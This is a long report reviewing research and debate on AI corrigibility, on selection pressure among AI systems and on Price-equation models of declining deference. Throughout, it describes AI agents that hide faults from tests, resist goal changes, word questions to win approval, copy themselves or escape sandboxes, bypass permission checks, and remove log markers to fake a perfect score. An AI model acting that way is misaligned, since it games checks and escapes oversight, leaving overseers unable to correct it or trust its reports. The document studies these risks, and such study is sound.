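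*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes an agent that aims for the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. The design also gives the agent a reason not to modify itself deliberately. Such an agent could let its developers correct every fault they found and still lack most of the self-correction Christiano hoped for.

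### The ship tested on a lake

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) criticizes the idea that developers can make an almost corrigible agent more corrigible by repairing its flaws. It compares them to a shipbuilder who may test only on a lake and must then promise a customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. No one has built a ship like it before. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix, so the builder soon has a ship that passes every test. Most of the difficulty remains, because the builder still has to work out how a storm, salt and rust differ from anything on the lake.

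For an AI system, the lake is the period when developers test it, while it has little control and has barely thought about itself. The ocean is an AI company after the system has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. Gillen expects testing to fix all the faults it can reveal and then "run out of fuel", because developers would have no visible faults left to learn from.

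Some invented numbers show how misleading the tests could become. Suppose that an agent has 100 faults, that tests can reveal 80 of them, and that each round of retraining removes half of those still visible. After five rounds, the tests reveal only two or three faults, 97% fewer than at the start, but the agent still has more than 22. Gillen adds that developers usually remove bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which may only teach the agent to pass the test. If one in five apparent fixes only hides a fault from the tests, the agent still has 38 faults, nearly all of them hidden.

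One of Gillen's examples of a hidden fault is an agent that consults an imagined overseer only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. During testing the overseer nearly always knows more, so the agent looks deferential, but later it consults the overseer less and less.

Gillen thinks the agent's help does not change the conclusion much. Before its circumstances change, the agent can only speculate about how the change will affect it, just as its developers do. Afterwards, it may no longer want to be fixed. Gillen considers the result "near guaranteed to fail", an estimate based on imagining in detail how a mind could pass every test and still go wrong. Gillen acknowledges that looking for faults this way may produce too many implausible ones.

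A commenter on the post asked why there could be no middle ground, in which the agent runs into a problem but still wants to be corrigible and reports it. People often stop endorsing a habit long before they break it. They also tend to lose a religion in stages, and a pastor who hears about their doubts along the way can step in. Gillen agreed that a middle ground can exist and that developers might sometimes succeed in stepping in the same way. For example, an agent could notice that it was gradually coming to know more than its overseer, and say so. But Gillen thought that most of the dangerous changes would happen faster, because an agent that can improve itself has more ways than a person to act on a new conclusion, and more to gain from doing so.

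Another commenter wondered whether training might be similar enough to deployment that a twofold safety margin would be enough, but thought this unlikely because current training differs too much from deployment.

The disagreement is therefore about how faults appear. Christiano's steps help if the important faults emerge slowly, because an agent that is still mostly corrigible has time to report them. If those faults appear all at once, or the agent loses its honesty early, it will no longer be corrigible enough to help when it is needed. Gillen gives reasons to expect many sudden changes but doesn't measure how many there are.

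Developers have begun to use AI systems to fix the faults that can be found in testing. Anthropic said it chose known alignment failures, such as deception, as a test for AI systems that do safety research because public benchmarks for them already exist, so researchers can score the results without relying on their own judgement. On tasks that are hard to supervise, it said, flawed human judgement would let an automated researcher's errors through. Success on the benchmarks would show that AI systems can help developers repair visible faults faster. Gillen's argument is about the faults that remain after the visible ones are repaired.

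### Close in behaviour, far apart in parameters

Harms came to share much of this worry. In November 2025 he argued that the picture of the ball in the bowl overlooks the difference between how close two agents are in behaviour and how close they are in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two agents can behave almost equally corrigibly and yet have very different parameters, and a small change to the parameters might change behaviour a lot. So an agent may behave almost corrigibly even though developers would have to change its parameters a great deal to make it fully corrigible.

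His example is a world in which neural networks can get close to full corrigibility but never reach it. Judged by its behaviour, a network in that world is well inside the basin. To reach full corrigibility, the developers would have to abandon neural networks and build an almost entirely new kind of mind, which might not be in the basin at all.

One reply in the discussion was that developers who make a large change just have to take care that the agent lands in the basin again, and that small changes might be enough anyway. But the same person thought small changes could also go wrong if flattering the overseer earns slightly more reward than being corrigible. Each update would then push the agent a little further towards flattery until it left the basin.

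Harms also withdrew his mathematical definition of the goal. In an addition to his 2024 post, he says that it "failed catastrophically". The definition scored an agent by how much difference people's values made to what happened. It calculated this difference by subtracting how well things would go in a baseline case, so an agent could raise its score by making things go terribly in that case. The baseline included the ordinary situation, in which people's instructions match their values, so an agent built to this definition would have had a reason to ruin the world in the circumstances it was most likely to meet.

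He kept corrigibility as the aim. He still thinks that a near miss at corrigibility is easier to recover from than a near miss at human values, but he now expects developers to run out of useful feedback early unless they have a much better theory of how minds work. A reviewer of the 2024 post, who started out more hopeful, reached a similar position, writing that the basin metaphor overstates an advantage that is weaker and less reliable but still important. That assessment is fair. The failed definition counts against one attempt to write corrigibility down, but an agent might still be able to learn it from examples.

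### Whether a learned goal stays put

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that even an agent that starts out corrigible can be relied on to repair itself. Developers can be confident that training will improve a system's predictions, because they measure each error and adjust the system to reduce it. They have no such measure of corrigibility, because a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can get the same score by taking the same actions for different reasons. So the agent has to monitor itself, but anything it learns might alter its goal, its understanding of corrigibility or its ability to monitor either.

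He illustrates this with an agent that tries to do whatever its overseer wants. It learns from a psychology book how much she loves her best friend, and because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what would happen if she ever tried to hurt him, and decides to help her with everything except that. The exception will probably never matter, but the agent now has something to protect from its overseer, even though it never chose to become less corrigible.

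Byrnes also warns that an agent can look almost perfectly corrigible without being corrigible. For example, an agent might always do what its overseer wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It would behave perfectly in more than 99.9% of situations, but it would still work against any attempt to remove the exception. He accepts that, on some definition, a "95% corrigible" agent would help make itself fully corrigible, and he thinks finding such a definition would be very useful.

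He originally argued that corrigibility is unlikely to be a basin. An agent would have to return to it after drifting in any of perhaps a million directions, and a claim with that many parts is unlikely to be true in all of them. If each part were 99.9999% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of all million being true would be only about 37%.

Critics replied that the parts are not independent. The lowest point of a valley has to be lower than the ground around it in infinitely many directions, yet valleys are common because the same geological forces shape all the slopes at once. Critics also pointed out that training and learning don't push an agent in every possible direction. Most random changes would make it worse at everything, so the likely updates lie in relatively few dimensions, and the agent has to be stable only along those. An agent that chooses its own changes can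 also avoid harmful ones for a single reason, much as a person would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to murder.

Byrnes answered that even the likely changes include every insight the agent might ever have. A person can refuse the pill because they know what it does, but nobody knows what a thought will do to them until they have had it. He also noted that valleys exist somewhere, but corrigibility is a particular spot that people picked in advance, so it is unlikely to be at the bottom of one.

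The critics seem right that counting directions proves little. But Byrnes's story doesn't depend on the count, because it requires only that one ordinary insight have an unforeseen effect. One critic replied that this is a problem for any goal, and that agents should get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent. Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but he worries that an agent might become dangerous before it gets good enough at keeping its goals stable. The basin argument gives no reason to expect these to happen in the reverse order.

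### Whether human values have a basin too

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, asks whether full corrigibility would be enough. An overseer may have mistaken values, including mistaken views about how to revise them. For example, some powerful people prefer advisers who reinforce what they already believe. An overseer and a corrigible agent together start with the overseer's mistakes, so they will reach good values only if human values have their own basin of attraction, meaning that people who start with somewhat mistaken values tend to correct them.

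This could weaken Christiano's case whether or not such a basin exists. If it does, an agent that tried to learn human values directly could start with errors and still arrive at the right values, so corrigibility would lose the advantage Christiano claimed for it. If it doesn't, a corrigible agent may faithfully help its overseer towards a bad outcome.

One reply was that both basins probably exist for people who are careful enough, but that they are wide in some dimensions and narrow in others. For example, principles of good reasoning may correct themselves more readily than particular moral beliefs. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, because he estimated that fewer than the equivalent of three people were working full time on the relevant philosophy. Another commenter thought that corrigibility at least avoids locking in the wrong values. Dai disagreed, because an overseer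 who dislikes counterarguments could lock them in just as firmly, whereas people might at least be able to inspect what a value-learning agent had learned and see the problem.

Dai's objection doesn't refute the six steps, because an agent could become steadily more corrigible to a person who never reconsiders anything. The objection does limit what developers can expect at the end of that process, since becoming more corrigible brings an agent closer to what its overseer wants but doesn't determine how those wants will change.

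### No direct test so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a nearly corrigible model makes itself more corrigible. Potham and Harms call the idea a hypothesis and propose ways to study it, but report no results. They would train models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters for corrigibility alone, then check whether that corrigibility survives further training and long periods of operation, and whether the models accept changes to their goals without hidden resistance. Some of their example training material replaces "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because models pick up unhelpful associations with the real one.

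Most of these checks would show whether corrigibility lasts, but testing for the basin itself would require models that start at several known distances from full corrigibility. Each model would help prepare the training data for its successor, and researchers would measure several generations with tests that none of the models had seen. If there is a basin, the models that start close enough should become more corrigible with each generation, while the others become less corrigible.

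Hudson tested the modified goals in small grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models, and found that they led agents to allow changes. This is evidence that an agent can accept repair by its developers, but existing experiments don't test whether it would seek further repair.

*Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer case of self-correction. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a question about probability while altering its internal activity to push it towards the topic of body positions. It began writing about body positions, then returned to the question without any prompting. If its developers had been using this outside intervention to correct it, the same behaviour would have been resistance to correction. So a model's ability to get itself back on course isn't by itself evidence for the basin.

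### An overseer who wants correction and can afford it

All six of Christiano's steps refer to "the overseer" as if there were one person with one set of wishes. Firm A's agent answers to both the customer's engineer and the firm, and a change that one considers a repair may look like damage to the other. A commenter under Christiano's essay raised a harder case, an AI system that enforces an agreement between two parties. It can't be corrigible by either of them, because that party could then change the system to escape the agreement. The suggested remedy was to have it answer to a court, which leaves open how to set up the court. Potham and Harms mention oversight by a team only as a subject for later research.

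The steps also depend on the overseer wanting to correct the agent. If the overseer is tired of questions, an act-based agent that gets better at predicting the overseer will ask fewer. Harms's agent is less exposed to this problem because its goal is for the overseer to be able to correct it, but it also obeys an overseer who decides not to check its behavior.

Finally, correcting an agent takes time that a developer may not have. Harms describes a slow and careful process of refinement, and he wrote that even developers with unlimited time would have good reason to expect disaster. In the one good outcome that Gillen foresees from iterating with AI help, engineers realise that they can't find the remaining faults and push for a pause. Either course requires a developer that can hold back a product. Suppose that Firm A's agent reports, a week before Firm B launches a rival, that it has been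 wording its questions to get a yes, and offers to be retrained. The agent has then done everything Christiano expects of it, but the firm still has to decide whether it can accept a month's delay for retraining.

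## Are AI systems subject to natural selection, and who does the selecting?

If Firm A takes a month to retrain its agent and half its customers leave for Firm B, the mix of agents in use changes even though no individual agent has. Whether this counts as natural selection depends on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential reproduction). Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and that the most successful systems will probably be those that escape human control.

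### The three conditions applied to AI

AI agents vary in their goals, their planning ability and how readily they stop to ask an overseer. Hendrycks expects them to vary more as companies, armies and individuals adapt general models to their own purposes. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disagrees, on the grounds that many models are monolithic entities that can't generate heritable variation themselves. A model stored on a server doesn't mutate, but engineers produce new variants whenever they retrain it, and Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation has to come from. The objection matters more when many products run on the same model, because those products may differ in deference only through their instructions and permission settings.

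A successor can inherit traits in at least four ways:

- **Weights.** Developers often start from an existing model's weights (its parameters), so the new model begins with the old one's habits.
- **Distilled outputs.** They can train a new model on an older model's answers, which passes on behaviour without copying any weights.
- **Training recipes.** Even a model trained from scratch may share its predecessor's data, architecture and training environments, which Hendrycks counts as inheritance.
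- **Product design.** A rival can copy a permission step, or leave it out, after seeing the product in use.

An agent's deference can depend on its weights or on the product built around it. An agent that has learned to ask for permission may keep the habit in its weights through several versions. If it asks only because the product has a permission step, the firm can remove that step in an afternoon without changing the model.

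AI systems can also pass on what they learn after release, which animals generally can't do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian inheritance, after the early theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, and models how it changes the speed of adaptation. If Firm A trains its agent to stop slanting its questions toward a yes, the next version can start with that correction.

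Reproduction is harder to define because it could mean running more copies of a system, selling it to more customers, building successors from it or having rivals imitate it. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Chrome spread when people downloaded it and when Microsoft built Edge on the same underlying technology. These measures can give different results. Firm B's agent might have most of the customers while other developers copy Firm A's way of logging changes. Anyone who claims that selection favours one firm's agent therefore has to specify which measure they are using.

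### How Hendrycks gets from competition to selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an organism's or system's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both.

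His story begins with ordinary business decisions. Firms check their agents' work carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct anything, they drop the checks to save time. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year finds it can just ask for a new campaign. More open-ended tasks require more access, so firms give agents bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do this lose to competitors that do it.

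Once agents have this much freedom, those with weaker constraints tend to do better because they have more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" may behave just like one told never to break it, until it has a profitable chance to break the law unnoticed. Hendrycks similarly argues that if one agent is easy to switch off and another has become essential to daily operations, people are more likely to switch off the first, so the second persists and spreads. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and may produce a new generation in minutes. By then, the original developers' intentions have little influence on the agents.

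Hendrycks describes this story as speculative, but he thinks the history of AI shows competition eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models learned arithmetic and coding from text without anyone planning it. At each stage, developers gained performance and lost some understanding of how the system worked. This is evidence that they will give up a safety property to get better results. It is weaker evidence about deference, because Deep Blue was easy to inspect but could not choose whether to consult anyone.

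His account of disappearing checks is more relevant. It doesn't depend on agents being selfish, because a customer who has seen no errors for a year may turn off the permission step to save time.

### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes them likely to become selfish. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from typical biological evolution in most of these respects. Engineers often make large, planned changes, whereas biological variation is mostly small and undirected. Firms copy ideas from one another, so the lineages of their systems mix. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop further and which to abandon.

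Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems with dog breeding. Breeders have favoured meek and obedient dogs in many breeds, and they often kill dogs that attack people or keep those dogs from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. In their view, he uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI is subject to it, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives.

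Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. AI systems would go feral if they began copying themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems would be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones.

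One objection is that market competition may produce results that no firm wants. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, which became much safer even though airlines competed for customers. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards, and failures were expensive. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

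Their reply shows that competition doesn't necessarily produce selfishness, but it leaves open whether agents will keep deferring. People breed some dogs to follow orders and others to act on their own. A herding dog works to a shepherd's whistle, whereas a livestock guardian dog stays with the flock overnight and decides for itself when to drive off a wolf. Similarly, customers who want agents to act without asking could make deference rare without making any agent selfish.

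Boudry and Friederich also discuss agents that understand what their breeders want and hide undesirable traits. They object that an agent would already have to be selfish to do this, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to a purely evolutionary explanation. But Omohundro's argument, which they set aside as outside their scope, is that an agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist changes to it, even with no history of selection.

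### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, their term for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In what they call breeder scenarios, humans choose the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it.

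Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), examines the examples given by Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, a sandboxed experiment, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. They evolved into parasites, and into parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that humans chose the tests that largely determine which agents produce successors.

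The two sides also disagree about what happens when people select for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news item from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak for coding agents, because a chess program only chooses moves, while a coding agent may be able to alter the logs and permissions its overseer relies on.

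Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder controls the selection. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different people select for different things at different stages. A developer may prefer docile systems, but a platform might then favour those that hold users' attention, and criminals might favour those that are good at hacking. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same trait. But this holds only if the people selecting AI systems also have varied preferences. If most customers want agents that spend less time waiting for approval, thousands of separate decisions could all reduce deference.

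A separate dispute concerns how close AI is to going feral. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow a transition to an ecosystem. They also expect imperfect attempts at control to favour systems that can evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

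Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks current systems remain domesticated. A commenter under Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) disagreed, citing an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can escape supervision, but to go feral in Boudry's sense, they would also have to keep producing copies that people didn't control.

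### Who selects now, and what they can see

Darwin wrote that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". Müller and colleagues think the same limit will be a problem for AI, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk but notes that breeders relied on visible traits for millennia. He and Friederich also mention that breeders had some unpleasant surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

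People can select for or against a trait without noticing it, if it affects something they do notice. Whether competition favours deference therefore depends on what the people choosing between AI systems know about it. No study seems to have measured what they know, but the information available to each group gives some indication.

Developers can see the most, because they can read an agent's logs, set up situations in which it should ask its overseer, and compare its behaviour across versions. They still can't be sure why it asks, since an agent that defers only while it thinks it is being tested may look the same as one that always defers. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, rather than on whole systems trying to survive. That fairly describes development, but a firm that releases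 one finished agent and discards another is also selecting between whole systems.

Developers may select against deference without measuring it. Suppose a firm compares two agents on an automated test with no engineer to answer questions. Each agent solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, but one stops to ask a question on a tenth of the tasks and never gets an answer. That agent scores 72%, so the firm releases the other. The Darwin Gödel Machine could have the same effect because it evaluates agents on fixing bugs and solving coding problems, so a tendency to ask permission would affect selection only if it changed those scores.

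**Buyers** notice an agent's questions, its delays and the bill. An engineer who rejects a faulty change sees the benefit of being asked, but this may be rare. If one change in 500 would destroy important data and the engineer reviews 20 changes a year, a question will prevent such a loss once every 25 years on average. The manager who renews the contract may never hear about it. Buyers also have trouble telling an honest question from one worded to get a yes. Aviation is therefore a less reassuring comparison, because crashes are public and passengers can easily understand what went wrong.

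**Investors** see less of the agent's behaviour. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes that, at least initially, humans will decide which AI systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. Investors influence this by funding some developers more than others, but they mostly see revenue, costs and growth. They may learn about poor deference from a lawsuit, but only after the damage is done, as Pan Am's investors did with poor security. If Firm A's agent starts wording its questions to get approval, investors may see only fewer complaints and faster work.

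**Regulators** usually rule products out instead of picking winners. They can require developers to demonstrate that an agent stops on command, keep records of approvals and report accidents. They can easily verify a permission step, but would need much closer testing to find out whether the agent manipulates its user. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can make little use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. This could show regulators when people are losing control of copying, but an agent whose copying is fully under human control can still fail to defer. Regulators could also require developers to publish accident records, which would help other selectors, such as buyers, compare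 agents on more than speed.

AI systems may also become selectors as they do more of the work of designing their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this selection wouldn't be blind, because an advanced AI could plan its own evolution. But its overseer wouldn't necessarily control that plan. If the AI is corrigible in Christiano's sense, it will try to build a successor that defers. Otherwise, its foresight may make deference disappear faster.

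### How literal the biological language is

Lewontin's three conditions apply literally to AI systems if reproduction includes people making copies. So does the basic prediction that the variants people copy most will become more common, as long as their successors resemble them. Hendrycks notes that the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of how traits change in a population, makes no reference to biology.

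Other evolutionary terms fit AI agents more loosely. "Mutation" suggests an accidental change, while engineers usually make changes for a reason. "Parent" suggests one or two sources, but a new agent may combine one firm's weights with another firm's product design. "Generation" could mean a new model, a software update or a fresh copy of the same agent. The language is most misleading when it suggests that today's agents are struggling to survive. Firm A's agents can lose most of their market to Firm B's without any of the agents trying to compete.

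Darwin's concept of unconscious selection fits better. He used it for breeders who favour certain animals and gradually change the breed without intending to, as distinct from methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a trait deliberately. A firm that releases the candidate with the higher test score may be unintentionally changing how deferential AI agents are, and so may a customer who renews the contract for the faster agent.

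## Can every agent correct itself while the population still becomes less corrigible?

Firm A's agents may become a little more corrigible with each version while its customers leave for Firm B, whose agents are less corrigible. The Price equation separates the effects of these two changes on the average corrigibility of agents in use.

### Two ways for an average to change

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, introduced the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) and later generalised it. It gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

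Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as an agent's corrigibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the number of successors the agent leaves. Δz is the difference in z between the agent and the average of its successors, and a bar means an average over the whole population.

The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is negative if agents with more of the trait tend to leave fewer successors. The transmission term, E[wΔz]/w̄, is the average change in the trait between agents and their successors, weighted by how many successors each agent leaves. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of growth in the market as a whole.

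Price gave a non-genetic example. Suppose students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and nobody's IQ changes while they take it. The students who pass will have a higher average IQ than the students who enrolled, entirely because of selection.

Suppose Firm A and Firm B each have 100 agents in use. Firm A's agents score 0.80 for corrigibility and Firm B's score 0.20, so the average is 0.50. A generation later, Firm A's agents have improved to 0.90 and Firm B's to 0.25, but Firm A has only 60 agents in use and Firm B has 140, so the average has fallen to 0.445. Selection lowered it by 0.12, and transmission raised it by 0.065.

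*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar effect "Simpson's paradox of safety", after the statistical puzzle in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Each agent may pass its safety tests while competition moves the population towards unsafe behaviour, so testing agents individually won't reveal the shift.

Christiano's basin argument, which is about transmission, gives reasons to expect that a nearly corrigible agent's successors will be more corrigible than the agent itself. Hendrycks makes a claim about selection, warning that developers who build altruistic AI systems will lose to others who build less altruistic ones. Both can be right, in which case the population's average corrigibility rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

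The equation can't predict which it will be. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that it follows from the definitions of its terms and is true of any population. Critics have compared it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. Predicting anything about AI agents also requires a model of which agents leave successors and how those successors differ from them.

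How the equation divides the change is also partly a convention. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version that puts the successors' traits in the covariance and gives every parent's change equal weight. For the two firms, that version attributes −0.13 to selection and +0.075 to transmission, which gives the same total of −0.055.

### Who pays for the harm

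Customers and developers have more reason to drop agents that defer to an overseer if other people bear the losses from accidents. The payoffs below and the two models after them are illustrations made for this report, with invented numbers.

Each system does work worth 1, and deferring to the overseer reduces that value by 0.05. Acting alone causes an expected harm of 0.10, and the developer bears a share L of that harm through compensation or lost sales.

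| Developer's share of the harm (L) | Developer's payoff if the system defers | Developer's payoff if it acts alone | Result for deferring systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5% handicap |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2% handicap |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No difference |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6% advantage |

Society as a whole does better with deference in every row, getting 0.95 rather than 0.90, because its total includes the harm no matter who bears it. Yet deferring systems become a smaller share of the population whenever L, the fraction of the harm that the developer bears, is below 0.5. Their disadvantage is s = 1 − 0.95/(1 − 0.10L), which is 0.05 when the developer bears none of the harm.

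*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) contains a similar conflict in a model of people who use AI either to complement their own work or to substitute for it. A population that starts with some early adopters of the complementary strategy starts to outperform the other population after 18 generations of learning. But when both strategies compete within one population, substitution spreads until it replaces the complementary strategy.

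### How quickly deferring systems lose their share

Let p be the share of systems that defer, and suppose a system's number of successors is proportional to its developer's payoff. A deferring system then leaves 1 − s successors for every one an autonomous system leaves. Let deferring systems count as corrigible and autonomous ones as not. This is a simplification, because a system that acts without asking might still stop on command.

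If self-correction keeps every corrigible lineage corrigible, and nobody makes an autonomous lineage corrigible, the ratio of corrigible to autonomous systems falls each generation to 1 − s times its previous value. Corrigible systems that start at 99% of the population then fall to 50% in about 90 generations at s = 0.05 and about 21 at s = 0.20.

A handicap near 0.20 can arise without a higher oversight cost. If buyers strongly favor whichever product is slightly better, so that growth is proportional to the fourth power of the payoff, the same 5% difference in payoff becomes a handicap of about 0.19.

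The decline is easy to miss at first. At s = 0.05, deferring systems still make up about 91% of the population after 45 generations, about half the time it takes them to lose their majority.

A more realistic model lets lineages change sides. Let u be the fraction of corrigible lineages that slip out each generation, and b the fraction of the others that people bring back. The share in the next generation is:

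p′ = [p(1 − s)(1 − u) + (1 − p)b]/(1 − sp)

The numerator adds the successors of deferring systems that stay corrigible to the successors of autonomous systems that become corrigible. The denominator is the total number of successors. With 1% of corrigible lineages slipping each generation, the share settles at these levels:

| Handicap (s) | None brought back | 1% brought back | 10% brought back |
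|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 16% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 5% | 47% |

At 86%, selection lowers the deferring share by about 0.6 of a percentage point each generation, and transmission raises it by the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes the same kind of balance in genetics. If a harmful mutation arises at a rate μ and selection acts against it with strength s, it settles at a frequency of about μ/s. Deferring systems in this market are like the harmful mutation, because selection keeps removing them and repair keeps producing more. If no corrigible lineage ever stopped deferring, their share would settle at b/s, or at 100% if b were at least as large as s.

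Bringing lineages back therefore matters more than keeping them from slipping. With s at 0.20 and b at 10%, eliminating slips would raise the share only from 47% to 50%. The basin argument supports a low u, since agents inside the basin tend to stay there. It gives no reason to expect a high b, because agents outside the basin have no tendency to return and may resist retraining. Developers, customers or regulators would have to keep bringing lineages back for as long as the handicap lasted.

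### When competition changes the agents themselves

So far, competition has changed only the number of systems of each kind. But Firm A may respond to losing customers by training its next agent to ask fewer questions, in which case competition also lowers the transmission term.

Frank explains that selection within a group changes what the group passes on, and that this change counts as transmission in a comparison between groups. Suppose Firm A trains ten candidate agents and releases the one that finishes the most tasks. This is selection among the ten candidates, but in a comparison of Firm A with Firm B, it counts as a change between one version of Firm A's agent and the next.

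*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives an example of how a shortcut can enter a lineage. Two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once but keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores highly on the task and uses the skill again. A model trained on the second agent's work may inherit the habit. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations will keep favouring such updates.

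A simple model of a single lineage includes both self-correction and this downward pressure. Full corrigibility is z = 1. Each generation, correction closes a fraction a of the remaining gap, while competition lowers z by d:

z′ = z + a(1 − z) − d

The lineage settles where the two effects cancel, at z = 1 − d/a. Suppose a is 0.2 and the edge of the basin is at 0.6. With d = 0.05, the lineage holds at 0.75, inside the basin. If the pressure doubles to d = 0.10, the effects would cancel at 0.5, but the lineage can't settle there because correction doesn't work outside the basin. It would cross the edge five generations after the doubling and then lose 0.10 in every generation.

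The agent corrects itself in each of those five generations. At z = 0.70, for instance, it closes a fifth of the gap, a gain of 0.06, but loses 0.10. A researcher who checked only whether the agent was helping to fix its faults would find that it was. The basin's edge limits the pressure a lineage can withstand as well as its starting point. With these numbers, d can be at most 0.08.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* suggests that faster self-improvement might not help. In its model of learning, which has the same form as the drift model, behaviour moves a fixed fraction of the way to a target each generation. If the evaluator has the wrong target, searching through more variants only gets the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. In the drift model, the lineage behaves exactly as if it were correcting itself towards a target of 1 − d/a instead of 1.

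Doubling a from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the resting point from 0.75 to 0.875, but only if d stayed at 0.05. If the process that speeds up correction also speeds up training for finished tasks, d may double too, and the lineage would return to 0.75 faster than before. Something like this happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

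The model may also overestimate the loss of corrigibility, because it assumes that competition removes the same amount, d, every time. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that learn from experience when to complete a task and when to follow a rule of conduct. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo what they learned. But if an agent's experience accumulates, the more it has learned from human judgements, the more task-only training it takes to undo that learning. An agent with limited memory has less protection. A lineage with a long record of rewarded deference might therefore withstand more pressure than a constant d implies, as long as its developers keep training on that record.

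### Assumptions that matter most

The share model keeps the handicap fixed, but in practice both payoffs that determine it will change. As agents improve, acting alone does less harm. If the expected harm fell from 0.10 to 0.04, autonomy would be better than deference for society as well as for the developer, with a payoff to society of 0.96 against 0.95. Society would then lose nothing on that job if deferring systems disappeared, but it could still lose elsewhere if the new agents were also harder to stop or retrain.

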